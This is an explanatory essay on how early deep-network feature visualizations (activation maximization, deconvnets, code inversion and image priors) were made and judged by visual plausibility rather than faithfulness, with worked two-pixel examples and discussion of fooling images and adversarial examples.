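# Visual plausibility as the evaluation standard for early deep network visualizations

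## How the pictures were made and what judging them by eye means

Feature visualization makes images that show what the parts of a trained neural network respond to. Computer vision researchers worked out most of its basic methods between 2009 and 2016. Networks trained on photographs were quickly getting better at naming objects in those years, but Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) observed in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* that understanding of what happened inside them lagged behind. Researchers judged the images mainly by eye. They considered an image good if a viewer could make out an object in it, such as a dog's face or a bell pepper, and they considered a method an advance if it gave clearer images than earlier methods. The clarity of an image does not establish whether it accurately represents the network.

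The approach has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a certain angle. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the network version as the same search for a cell's "preferred stimuli". Someone studying a network has an advantage over Hubel and Wiesel because they can inspect every number inside it and how each pixel affects that number.

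### Units, activations and gradients

A convolutional network turns an image into a list of class scores by passing it through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a filter, which is a small grid of learned weights, slides across the input. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The results for one filter form a grid called a channel or feature map. Many networks then apply pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Later layers apply the same operations to the previous layer's channels, so their responses depend on larger regions of the image and on more complicated combinations of features. The last few layers drop the grid arrangement, and each value in them depends on every value in the layer before. The final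 layer produces one score for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

AlexNet, the 2012 network that many of these researchers studied in some version, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, give its size as 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters.

A unit is one neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer, and its activation is a number that depends on the input image. A channel produces a grid of values, so its activation is either the value at one position or the sum of the grid. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues used, the fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a 13 by 13 grid. Channel 151 responds to the faces of people, cats and lions, although none of the 1,000 training classes is "face".

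The gradient of an activation with respect to the input measures how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains this with a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels. The gradient at each pixel is then that pixel's weight, and a large weight means an important pixel. For images very close to a given photograph, a weighted sum also approximates a deep network, and the gradient supplies the weights. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass. Training adjusts the network's weights while the images stay fixed, whereas visualization by optimization keeps those weights fixed and adjusts the image.

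### Three families of picture

In the first family, an optimization procedure generates images that strongly activate a chosen unit. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) named this technique activation maximization. It usually starts from random noise, and it needs the trained network but no photographs.

Backward projections start from a real photograph instead. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced the deconvnet for this purpose. The photograph first goes forward through the network, which records where the largest value in each pooling neighbourhood lay. The researcher picks one activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and sends the remaining signal back down. At each layer, the deconvnet puts values back at the recorded positions, removes negative values and applies the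 filters in reverse. The result looks like a small piece of the original photograph, with the structures that contributed most to the activation standing out. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues are also backward projections, and show the size of the gradient at each pixel of one photograph. Guided backpropagation, a later variant, differs from both in which signals it lets through on the way down.

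Code inversion concerns a whole layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, take a photograph x₀, record its activations Φ(x₀) at one layer, and search for an image x whose activations at that layer are as close as possible to the recorded ones. The quantity to reduce is

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖²

together with terms that favour natural-looking images. Many different images may match the same activations. Where the reconstructions differ from one another, the layer has thrown information away: if they show the same object in different places, for example, the layer no longer fixes its position.

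Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) divide the field differently in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They group activation maximization with code inversion because both reconstruct an input. Another class contains methods that alter a photograph, for instance by covering part of it with a grey square, and measure how the activations change.

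Besides synthesizing images, researchers looked up the photographs that excite a unit most, often displaying the top nine. But a photograph of a bird on a branch does not reveal whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and nine photographs can miss some of what a unit responds to. Yosinski and colleagues examined a channel whose top nine photographs all showed dog faces. The channel also responded to flowers on a blanket, which the optimized images partly showed, but none of the nine photographs contained flowers.

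### Activation maximization on two pixels

Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x. Erhan and colleagues looked for the image of a fixed overall size that makes the activation largest:

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The search proceeds by small steps along the gradient, with a step size η:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

After each step they rescaled the image to the fixed size, and they stopped when the activation no longer rose by much.

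In a two-pixel example, a unit computes a(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂. Pixel values run above and below zero, where zero is mid-grey. The unit acts as a tiny edge detector, responding most when the left pixel is bright and the right one is dark. Its gradient is (4, −3) for every image. The starting image is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and activation 0. One step with η = 0.1 gives (1.0, 0.5) and an activation of 2.5. Rescaling to length 1 gives roughly (0.89, 0.45), with an activation of about 2.24. Further steps lead to (0.8, −0.6), where the activation reaches its maximum of 5. If the length were not fixed, the activation would keep rising by 2.5 at every step.

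The final image is proportional to the weights, so for such a unit the picture leaves nothing out. Erhan and colleagues noted that this holds for first-layer units in general. Deeper units are harder to picture because their gradient changes from image to image and gradient ascent can end at any of several local maxima. In large networks, gradient ascent alone usually produces something that looks like noise. Most later researchers therefore added an image prior, a term R(x) that penalizes unnatural-looking images, and maximized a(x) − R(x).

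For the two-pixel unit, if R(x) is 2.5 times the squared length of the image, the best image is still (0.8, −0.6). Adding 2.5 times the squared difference between the pixels to R(x), as a crude penalty for roughness, changes the best image to about (0.33, −0.13). The left pixel now looks two and a half times as important as the right one, although the unit's weights are still in a ratio of four to three. An optimized picture always depends on both the unit and the prior, and a viewer who sees only the picture cannot tell how much each contributed.

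### Plausibility and faithfulness

A picture is visually plausible if it looks to a human viewer like a sensible account of what a network detects. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network computes, whether or not it looks sensible. In papers of the period, the usual sign of plausibility was that a viewer could name what the picture showed. But a recognizable picture can still be implausible, as a perfectly clear teapot would be for the "bell pepper" unit.

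Most of these terms are newer than the pictures they are applied to here. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in this form for systems that process language, and complained that many authors conflated the two. They did not claim to have invented the distinction, and listed earlier names for both properties. In computer vision, the idea was available before the period ended, since Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, had already defined the faithfulness of a visualization as its ability to accurately explain the function the model learned.

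Two invented cases show that a plausible picture may or may not be faithful. Suppose a unit responds to wheels, and its picture shows several round, spoked shapes. A viewer calls it a wheel detector, and photographs with wheels do raise its activation while photographs without them do not. The picture is plausible and faithful. Now suppose another unit responds to yellow and black stripes wherever they occur. Its picture shows a complete school bus, because the prior pulled the optimization towards whole objects and a school bus has those stripes. The viewer calls it a bus detector, but a wasp or a roll of hazard tape would activate the unit just as much, so the picture is plausible but unfaithful.

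A picture can also be faithful without looking like anything recognizable. For example, a unit might respond to a very fine grain of alternating light and dark pixels. Its picture would look like television static, and adding a faint layer of that static to any photograph would raise the unit's activation. Finally, a picture can be neither plausible nor faithful, as when the optimization stops too early and leaves a grey smear for a unit that responds to vertical bars.

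Someone choosing among these four pictures by eye would keep the wheel and the bus and throw out the static and the smear. But the wheel and the static are the ones worth keeping to learn about the network. Looking more closely at the bus would not expose the mistake, which could only be found by giving the network new inputs, such as the wasp.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an interpretation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. A person who could tell by looking that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People can still take part in the evaluation. In one test they discuss, people see an input and its explanation and predict what the model will do. They are scored on how often their predictions match the model's behaviour, and nobody asks them whether the explanation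 looked good.

They also warn that explanations can be useful without being accurate. A system could mark randomly chosen sensible words as important when its answer is right, and randomly chosen punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the markings would not show how the system reached any answer.

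One argument for plausibility is that people can't learn from a picture they can't interpret, which is why Nguyen and colleagues defend restricting the search to interpretable images. Selvaraju and colleagues expect a trade-off between interpretability and faithfulness, since a completely faithful explanation of a deep network would be the entire description of the network, which is unreadable. Jacovi and Goldberg also regard strict faithfulness as unattainable and propose evaluating it by degree. There is still no settled way to measure this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, researchers rely on proxy tests whose results can vary across tasks and models.

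### When looking becomes the standard

Visual plausibility is the evaluation standard when a conclusion about a method rests on someone looking at its images. Looking is not itself a flaw, since every visualization involves it. The conclusion may be a claim of success, as when Yosinski and colleagues offered "what we believe are the most interpretable images" for large networks so far. It may also be a choice of setting, as when Simonyan and colleagues maximized a class's raw score instead of its softmax probability. They said they did this partly because the probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall, and partly because the alternative images "were not visually prominent". Or the conclusion may be a ranking of methods, as when Grün and colleagues judged progress among backward methods from a row of example images, with guided backpropagation the sharpest.

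*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, a 2018 survey of the field, identifies subjective interpretation as a major limitation. It notes that researchers typically evaluate their own methods by visual inspection, and it calls for a metric instead. Erhan and colleagues had acknowledged early on that they had no objective measure for comparing their three techniques, and then preferred activation maximization because of how its results looked.

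When pictures are used to suggest hypotheses, the hypotheses can be checked by other means. Zeiler and Fergus looked at deconvnet pictures of AlexNet's first two layers and noticed that the first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies with little in between, and that the second layer showed artefacts caused by the first layer's coarse sampling of the image. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved the spacing between samples from four pixels to two. The new pictures looked cleaner, and when Zeiler and Fergus tested how well the altered network classified photographs, it did better than the original. If the pictures had misled them, the classification error could have shown it. Yosinski and colleagues checked the face channel they had found in a similar but less formal way, by moving themselves and various objects in front of a webcam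 and watching whether the activation followed.

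## From interpretable digit features to unreadable optimized images, 2009–2014

Activation maximization first worked on networks much smaller than AlexNet that had learned without labels. Researchers could already display such a network's first layer by drawing each unit's weights as a small picture. These pictures look like pen strokes in networks trained on handwritten digits, and often look like edges in networks trained on photographs. Erhan and colleagues wanted similar pictures for the second and third layers, where a unit's weights apply to the outputs of other units instead of to pixels.

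### Digits and small patches

Erhan and colleagues used two kinds of network. In a deep belief net, each layer learns which patterns are probable in the layer below, so the network can also generate new images. A stacked denoising autoencoder learns, one layer at a time, to restore inputs partly corrupted with noise. The researchers trained both kinds on 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and again on 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from natural photographs.

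For each unit, they ran the optimization from nine random images, with the image's norm fixed at the average for the training examples, and kept the result with the highest activation. They also tried keeping individual pixels within the range found in real digits but dropped this constraint, reporting only that it "produced worse results".

Erhan and colleagues used nine starting points to search for the image that most activated a unit. Most of the searches led to roughly the same image with about the same activation, which they found very surprising because each search could have ended at a different local maximum. The result suggested that one image could characterize a unit. Some of the third-layer images from networks trained on digits looked like "pseudo-digits", and the images from networks trained on photographs included gratings and corners.

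They also ran a numerical check, feeding each optimized pattern to the other units in the layer and measuring their responses. After adjusting for units that respond to very many patterns, they found that the strongest responses mostly came from the unit the pattern was made for. This suggests that a pattern is largely specific to one unit, but the check does not depend on what the pattern looks like, and a patch of static could have passed it. Nobody tested the units on corners, so the check does not establish whether "corner detector" is a correct description of a unit.

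Activation maximization was one of three methods in the study. For the second, which applied only to deep belief nets, Erhan and colleagues fixed one unit "on", let the network generate images, and averaged them. The third, which other researchers had published earlier, adds up pictures of the previous layer's filters, weighted by the strength of their connections to the unit. Erhan and colleagues kept the 100 filters with the strongest connections, a number they called "(subjective) optimal".

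On the digits, the averaged samples nearly always had the shape of a digit. The weighted sums seemed to contain only parts of what activation maximization found, and activation maximization gave sharper patterns. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues preferred activation maximization for its "more interesting results", even though the averaged samples were more recognizable. They suggested that image parts may represent a single unit more accurately, because a generated sample also reflects all the other units that helped to produce it. They did not test this argument about faithfulness.

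They also knew that visual inspection could mislead them. The deep belief net trained on photographs had first-layer filters without the neat, localized edges that the autoencoder had learned, and someone who saw only those filters might have dismissed the network as a bad model. Its second layer, however, contained edge-like features and gratings. They concluded that "appearances can be deceiving". Because the evidence that changed their minds was another set of pictures, the episode supports looking at more layers but leaves open how to check what one sees there.

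The method stopped working well on patches of only 20 by 20 pixels. Different starting points no longer led to the same solution, and the averaged samples from the deep belief net were no longer interpretable. Erhan and colleagues suspected that digits and tiny patches were easy cases because such images vary in relatively simple ways. They expected convolutional networks to make good visualizations possible for larger images.

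### Named units and large photographs

Simonyan and colleagues believed they were the first to apply the technique to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind AlexNet's 1,000 classes. Because the network was trained on labels, each output unit corresponded to a known class, so a picture for the "bell pepper" unit should show a bell pepper, and anyone could see whether it did. This made recognizability an easy test to apply, at least for output units. In an unsupervised network, nobody knows in advance what a unit should respond to, and Simonyan and colleagues noted that one earlier group had needed a separate set of labelled images to find the unit for a particular class.

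The images were also far larger. The version of AlexNet that Yosinski and colleagues studied takes 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers, compared with 784 for a digit and 144 for a small patch. Simonyan and colleagues got pictures with some visible class features by penalizing large pixel values. Without such constraints, the optimization usually produced what Yosinski and colleagues called "hacks": extreme pixel values, regular high-frequency patterns (fine detail that alternates over a few pixels), and copies of one motif scattered without any overall structure.

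Extreme values arise because brightening a helpful pixel usually keeps raising the activation, as in the two-pixel example. The scattered copies have a similar cause. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that changing an image pixel by pixel makes it hard to coordinate distant regions but easy to add another local feature. Several published pictures for the "bell pepper" unit show pieces of shiny green skin all over the image but no whole pepper.

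Yosinski and colleagues proposed an explanation for the high-frequency patterns based on the network's first layer, where some edge filters respond to coarse edges and others to fine ones. They averaged the filters' activations over the ImageNet validation photographs, all image positions and four separately trained networks. The average was 90 for the five lowest-frequency filters and 5.4 for the five highest-frequency filters. The difference probably arises because the photographs contain much more coarse variation in brightness than fine variation.

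If fine and coarse filters are to influence a second-layer unit equally, its weight for a fine filter must be about 17 times its weight for a coarse one, for example 0.185 against 0.011, so that each typically contributes 1. Backpropagation multiplies the signal by the same weights on its way down to the pixels. The gradient therefore favours changes in the fine filters, and repeated steps fill the image with fine detail. On this account, a unit whose optimized image looks like static could respond mainly to coarse shapes in ordinary photographs.

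Yosinski and colleagues called this hypothesis "only one tentative explanation" and asked for more study. They measured the activations but inferred the larger weights, and they assumed that a filter's average activation represents its usual behavior.

### Random directions

Two other results made it harder to trust pictures of units. In the first, which concerned real images, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned whether single units deserve special attention. Their co-authors on the paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, included Dumitru Erhan, who had led the 2009 study, and Rob Fergus, who had helped develop the deconvnet.

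Write φ(x) for the list of activations in one layer when the network sees image x. The activation of unit i is the i-th number in the list. A random direction v instead gives every unit in the layer a random weight and adds up the results. In each case the researchers looked for the images that make the value largest:

single unit: x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

random direction: x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩

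Here eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Szegedy and colleagues searched only images that the network had not been trained on, using the test digits for a digit network and the validation photographs for AlexNet.

The top images for both single units and random directions had visible themes, such as a round stroke in the lower part of a digit for a unit and a loop at the lower left for a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents, and that the meaning probably lies in the whole space of activations.

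Their evidence was itself visual. They looked at rows of images and described them, but did not score how closely the images in a row resembled each other. Images with similar activations tend to look alike, so a viewer may find a theme in the top images for almost any direction. A sceptic could instead conclude that such a theme does not show that the direction is meaningful, and that a theme in the top nine photographs for a unit is weak evidence about the unit too. The claim that units are no better than random directions has not held up well, since *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that a measured form of interpretability falls significantly when random combinations replace single units.

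"Intriguing properties of neural networks" introduced adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choice. They showed several photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" after changes a viewer can hardly see. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Like activation maximization, the search followed the network's gradients, and it changed the label without drawing anything a person would recognize as the new class.

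### Unrecognizable images with high confidence

The second result came from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They studied a version of AlexNet and a digit classifier called LeNet, which misclassified only 0.94 per cent of test digits. They wanted images that these networks would classify with high confidence, meaning a high softmax probability, and had hoped the images would be recognizable.

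Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. The algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks a stored image, alters a copy at random and feeds the copy to the network. If the network gives the copy a higher probability for any class than it gave that class's stored image, the copy replaces the stored image.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the algorithm with two ways of encoding an image. In the direct encoding, every pixel starts as random noise and changes independently, so the images look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small evolving network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces symmetrical and repetitive patterns. People had already used the indirect encoding on the website Picbreeder to breed recognizable pictures by choosing which images would become parents of the next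 generation. AlexNet's labels for those pictures often matched their makers' own, so the encoding could produce images that both people and networks recognize.

| Images | Network | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Static-like, evolved | LeNet | 200 | 99.99% |
| Regular patterns, evolved | LeNet | 200 | 99.99% |
| Static-like, evolved | AlexNet | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Regular patterns, evolved | AlexNet | 5,000 | 88.11% |
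| All validation photographs | AlexNet | – | 60.3% |
| Correctly classified photographs | AlexNet | – | 86.7% |

The evolved digits looked nothing like handwriting. AlexNet was harder to fool with static, but evolved static still reached at least 99 per cent confidence for 45 of the network's 1,000 classes. With regular patterns, AlexNet's median confidence was about as high as for photographs it classified correctly. Since evolution uses no gradients, fine detail in the gradient cannot explain all of these images.

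Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a third kind of fooling image. They started from the mean ImageNet image with a little noise added and maximized the softmax probability of a class until it reached 99.99 per cent. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Penalizing large pixel values made them more recognizable but lowered the average confidence to about 98.6 per cent. Stronger blurring made some images clearer, but many classes then never reached 99 per cent.

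These numbers ruled out simply preferring whichever optimized picture excites its unit most, since by that measure a picture of static could beat one with a visible dog's face. Researchers who wanted pictures they could use needed another criterion. Recognizability was easy to judge, and it was apparently what the failed images lacked.

### Two readings of an unreadable picture

The leading hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues was that the optimizer leaves the region of natural images, so the resulting picture shows how the network behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. A classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, but not the probability of the image itself. It divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, though photographs occupy only a small part of that space. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "starfish" region and still be far from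 every photograph of a starfish. The 2019 survey describes activation maximization without a prior as treating all images as equally likely.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added an argument about why large images make this so easy. If an activation is a weighted sum of n input values with an average weight size of m, changing every value by ε in the helpful direction raises the activation by

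ε · m · n

If the weights have an average magnitude of m = 0.01, changing two input values by ε = 0.007 each, in the direction that raises the activation, adds 0.00014 to it. Changing all 154,587 input values of an AlexNet image by the same amount adds almost 11. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for this to apply to them. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are unusually non-linear in adversarial directions, which weakens the argument.

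Retraining gives the first reading some support. AlexNet divides its confidence among 1,000 classes and has no class for "none of these". Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images, trained a new network and ran the evolution again. The median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The new network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures into the added class, so it had learned to distinguish the general style of these images from photographs. But for LeNet, evolution still found high-confidence fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining.

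On the other reading, the network detects features that are really in the odd image. Once viewers know the label, they can see something typical of the class in many of the evolved patterns. The "baseball" image has red stitching on white, the "remote control" image has a grid of buttons, and the "starfish" image combines orange with the blue of water. Evolution only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, and a few may be enough.

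Nguyen and colleagues tested whether repetition raised a network's confidence by removing some of the repeated elements from their images. In many cases the confidence dropped slightly. They inferred that networks tend to learn smaller features instead of the global structure of objects, since a network that had learned how many ears a fox has should be less confident when an image contains dozens. The images also worked on networks they had not been evolved for. A second AlexNet, trained from a different random start, gave the same top label to about 64 per cent of them. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was roughly a fifth, still far above the one in a thousand expected by chance.

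It is less clear whether people can see these features without help. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports an experiment in which 200 people looked at 48 evolved images and chose between AlexNet's label and one taken at random from the other images. They could anticipate AlexNet's choice. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes such agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the limited choice of answers. It reports that agreement fell to near chance in better controlled experiments, though neither paper's results establish which features the network itself uses.

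The two readings can both be true. An image of red stitching can be unlike any photograph and still contain the feature by which the network identifies baseballs. Adversarial examples also suggest that unreadable patterns can matter in photographs, because a faint pattern changes the network's label for an image that otherwise looks normal. As with the school-bus picture, deciding between the readings for a particular unit would require testing new inputs, such as ordinary photographs with and without the suspected pattern.

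The effect of an image prior depends on why the optimized images are unreadable. If the optimizer has moved away from natural images, a prior brings it back to the inputs that the network was trained to handle. If the network relies on patterns such as stitching or static, a prior that favours whole, smooth objects can hide this. Yosinski and colleagues leaned towards a stronger prior. Some of their regularized pictures showed beetles with a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. They acknowledged the common view that a classifier might identify a jaguar by its spots and ignore its four legs, but took the beetles as a sign that the network had learned something about whole objects, and suggested that earlier priors "may simply have been too weak".

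## Image priors that made optimized pictures recognizable

Between 2013 and 2016, researchers tried about a dozen ways to steer activation maximization and code inversion toward natural-looking images. Some add a penalty R(x), like those in the two-pixel example. Others alter the image between gradient steps or start the search from something other than noise. The last of them to appear search over the inputs of a second network instead of over pixels. Each prior builds in an assumption about what photographs look like and removes a particular defect from the pictures.

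### Penalties on brightness and roughness

Simonyan and colleagues used the simplest penalty. For a class c with score S_c, they looked for the image

I* = arg max S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They had subtracted the average training image from every photograph before training, so a value of zero stands for the average colour at that position. The search started from an image of zeros, and they added the average image back at the end.

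This penalty stops a few extreme pixel values from dominating the picture. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues interpret it as a Gaussian prior, which assumes that pixel values scatter around the average image in a bell curve. Shuffling the values would leave the sum unchanged, so the penalty does not favour a smooth shape over static of the same contrast.

Two penalties with more effect on the picture came from work on code inversion by Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. Because a layer's activations do not fix every detail of the photograph, Mahendran and Vedaldi proposed recovering some of the missing detail by searching only among natural images. Part of what appears in such a reconstruction therefore comes from the prior by design. Since nobody has a formula for the set of natural images, they used two simple substitutes.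 The first is the alpha-norm:

R_α(x) = Σ |xᵢ|^α, with α = 6

Doubling a pixel's value multiplies its penalty by 64, compared with 4 for the squared norm. Values inside the normal range cost very little and values outside it cost a great deal, so the image keeps a realistic range of brightness. The other substitute, total variation, concerns differences between neighbouring pixels:

R_V(x) = Σ ((xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²)^(β/2)

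The total variation penalty removes speckle and fine patterns, on the assumption that images consist of patches of nearly uniform colour. For a single row of pixels, its formula reduces to the sum of |xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ|^β. The table applies this formula to four rows of four pixels each.

| Row | Pixel values | Squared norm | Total variation, β = 1 | Total variation, β = 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Even | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
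| Edge | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| Ramp | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Spike | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 9 | 6 | 18 |

The spike has the lowest squared norm of the four rows and the highest total variation. With β = 1, the edge and the ramp have the same penalty because it depends only on the total change. With β = 2, the edge's penalty is three times the ramp's, so the optimizer will tend to turn sharp edges into gradual ones.

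Mahendran and Vedaldi first set the exponent β to 1 and found small spikes in their reconstructions, at the positions where the network samples the image. In two dimensions, the penalty for a sharp boundary at β = 1 grows with the boundary's length, so a tiny dot around a pixel gives that pixel the required value with the smallest penalty. Raising β to 2 removed the spikes but made the image look washed out. Exponents below 1 often match the differences between neighbouring pixels in real photographs better, but they make the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore moved away from the statistics of photographs to remove a visible artefact.

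They also needed to decide how much each penalty should count. They scaled the weights so that an image with typical pixel values, and typical differences between neighbours, would have penalties of about 1, similar in size to the error term. For the alpha-norm this gives

λ_α ≈ σ^α / (H · W · B^α)

where H and W are the height and width of the image, B is the limit of the natural pixel range (usually 128) and σ is the average norm of natural images. The weight for total variation has the same form, with B replaced by a small fraction of B, for example 1 per cent, as the expected difference between neighbours. These numbers come from photographs and not from the network under study.

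In their later paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the alpha-norm to each pixel's overall colour intensity, because treating red, green and blue separately might slightly distort the colours. They also added a hard limit at twice the typical intensity, which was not enough by itself because pixels tended to settle at the extremes without the alpha-norm. Some limit on intensity matters most for activation maximization in networks without normalization layers, where increasing the image's contrast increases the activations by the same factor.

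### Inversion with weak and strong smoothing

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how the strength of smoothing affects inversion error. They inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 validation photographs, using three weights for total variation. They defined this error as the distance between the activations of the reconstruction and those of the original photograph, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs.

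| Layer | Weight 0.5 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 | Weight they chose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% | 0.5 |
| Third convolutional | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 5 |
| First fully connected | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 50 |
| Class scores | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 50 |

For the last layers, they chose the strongest smoothing because it made the reconstructions easier to interpret, although it gave the largest error. With a much weaker prior, the inversions still matched the network's activations very accurately but had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". The pictures were therefore recognizable because of the smoothing, not because they closely matched the activations. In a few middle layers, however, moderate smoothing also reduced the error slightly.

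The reconstructions from convolutional layers looked like the original photographs, with more blur at greater depth. Those from the fully connected layers contained parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph. For example, reconstructions of a flamingo from the last layers showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded from the lack of detail that the network captures just a sketch of the object. But they had used a smoothing weight 100 times higher for these layers than for the first ones, which probably removed some of the detail. Their conclusion has separate support, because an image without the detail produces nearly the same class scores, so the scores do not depend on it. However, the unnatural images from the weak prior also produce nearly the same scores, so the scores are not evidence that the sketch is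 the better description.

Smoothing can also make a property of the network easier to see. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from only the activations at the central 5 by 5 positions of a layer. The prior pushed towards a blank all parts of the image that did not affect those activations, leaving a picture of the region that did. In some layers, this region was much smaller than the theoretical receptive field, the full area of the image connected to those positions.

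### Operations between gradient steps

Yosinski and colleagues applied their priors as operations instead of subtracting a penalty. After each gradient step, an operator r replaces the image with a slightly more regular version of itself:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

Applying operations directly to the image is more flexible than adding penalties, since some useful operations do not correspond to any penalty formula. Yosinski and colleagues used four operations. The first multiplies every pixel by (1 − θ), where θ is a small number, and serves the same purpose as the squared-norm penalty. The second is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Blurring several times with a narrow filter has the same effect as blurring once with a wide one, so they saved time by blurring only every fourth step. Blurring suppresses high-frequency patterns, on the assumption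 that real images contain little fine detail. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) pointed out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that it also removes sharp edges that belong in the picture.

The other two operations clear the background. The gradient is rarely exactly zero anywhere, so even pixels far from the main object gradually develop a pattern that raises the activation a little. One clipping rule measures the intensity of each pixel across its three colours and sets the faintest ones to zero. The other sets to zero the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Measuring a contribution exactly would mean blanking one pixel at a time and running the network again, so Yosinski and colleagues estimated it from the gradient, summing over the three colours c:

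contribution of a pixel ≈ |Σ_c x_c · ∂a/∂x_c|

For the two-pixel unit a(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ and the image (0.8, −0.6), the contributions are 3.2 and 1.8. Because the unit is a weighted sum, setting either pixel to zero lowers the activation by exactly that pixel's contribution. In a deep network, the contribution only approximates the drop.

Both rules assume that an image shows one subject on an empty background. Yosinski and colleagues published four combinations of settings, one of which removed the 90 per cent of pixels with the smallest estimated contributions. Each of those pixels matters little, but many small contributions can add up to a large activation, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued about adversarial examples. If a unit responds to a faint texture spread over the whole image, its picture could show only a few patches of that texture.

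Jitter first appeared in a 2015 Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka. Before each gradient step, the method shifts the image by a random number of pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi write the goal as the average error over all shifts τ of up to T − 1 pixels in each direction:

x* = arg min R(x) + C · E_τ[ℓ(Φ(shift(x, τ)), Φ₀)]

Here ℓ is the error, Φ₀ is the target and C balances the error against the penalties. The program draws a new random shift at each step instead of computing the average. Early layers of a network sample the image coarsely, and a fixed image can develop patterns that line up with the sampling positions. Random shifts spread the gradient over the pixels in between, which usually gives crisper pictures. The assumption is that moving an image by a few pixels does not change what it shows. According to Nguyen and colleagues, jitter does not correct unnatural colours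 or repeated fragments.

### Using photographs as material

To get more natural colours, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) compared small patches of the optimized image with patches from real photographs and favoured images whose patches had matching colours. They assumed that every small region of an image should look like a small region of some photograph. Nguyen and colleagues report that this substantially improved the colours of inversions. The results for activation maximization still lacked detail and contained duplicated fragments, such as several pieces of lighthouse in a picture for the "beacon" unit. A patch prior cannot prevent this duplication because it does not constrain where patches appear in the image.

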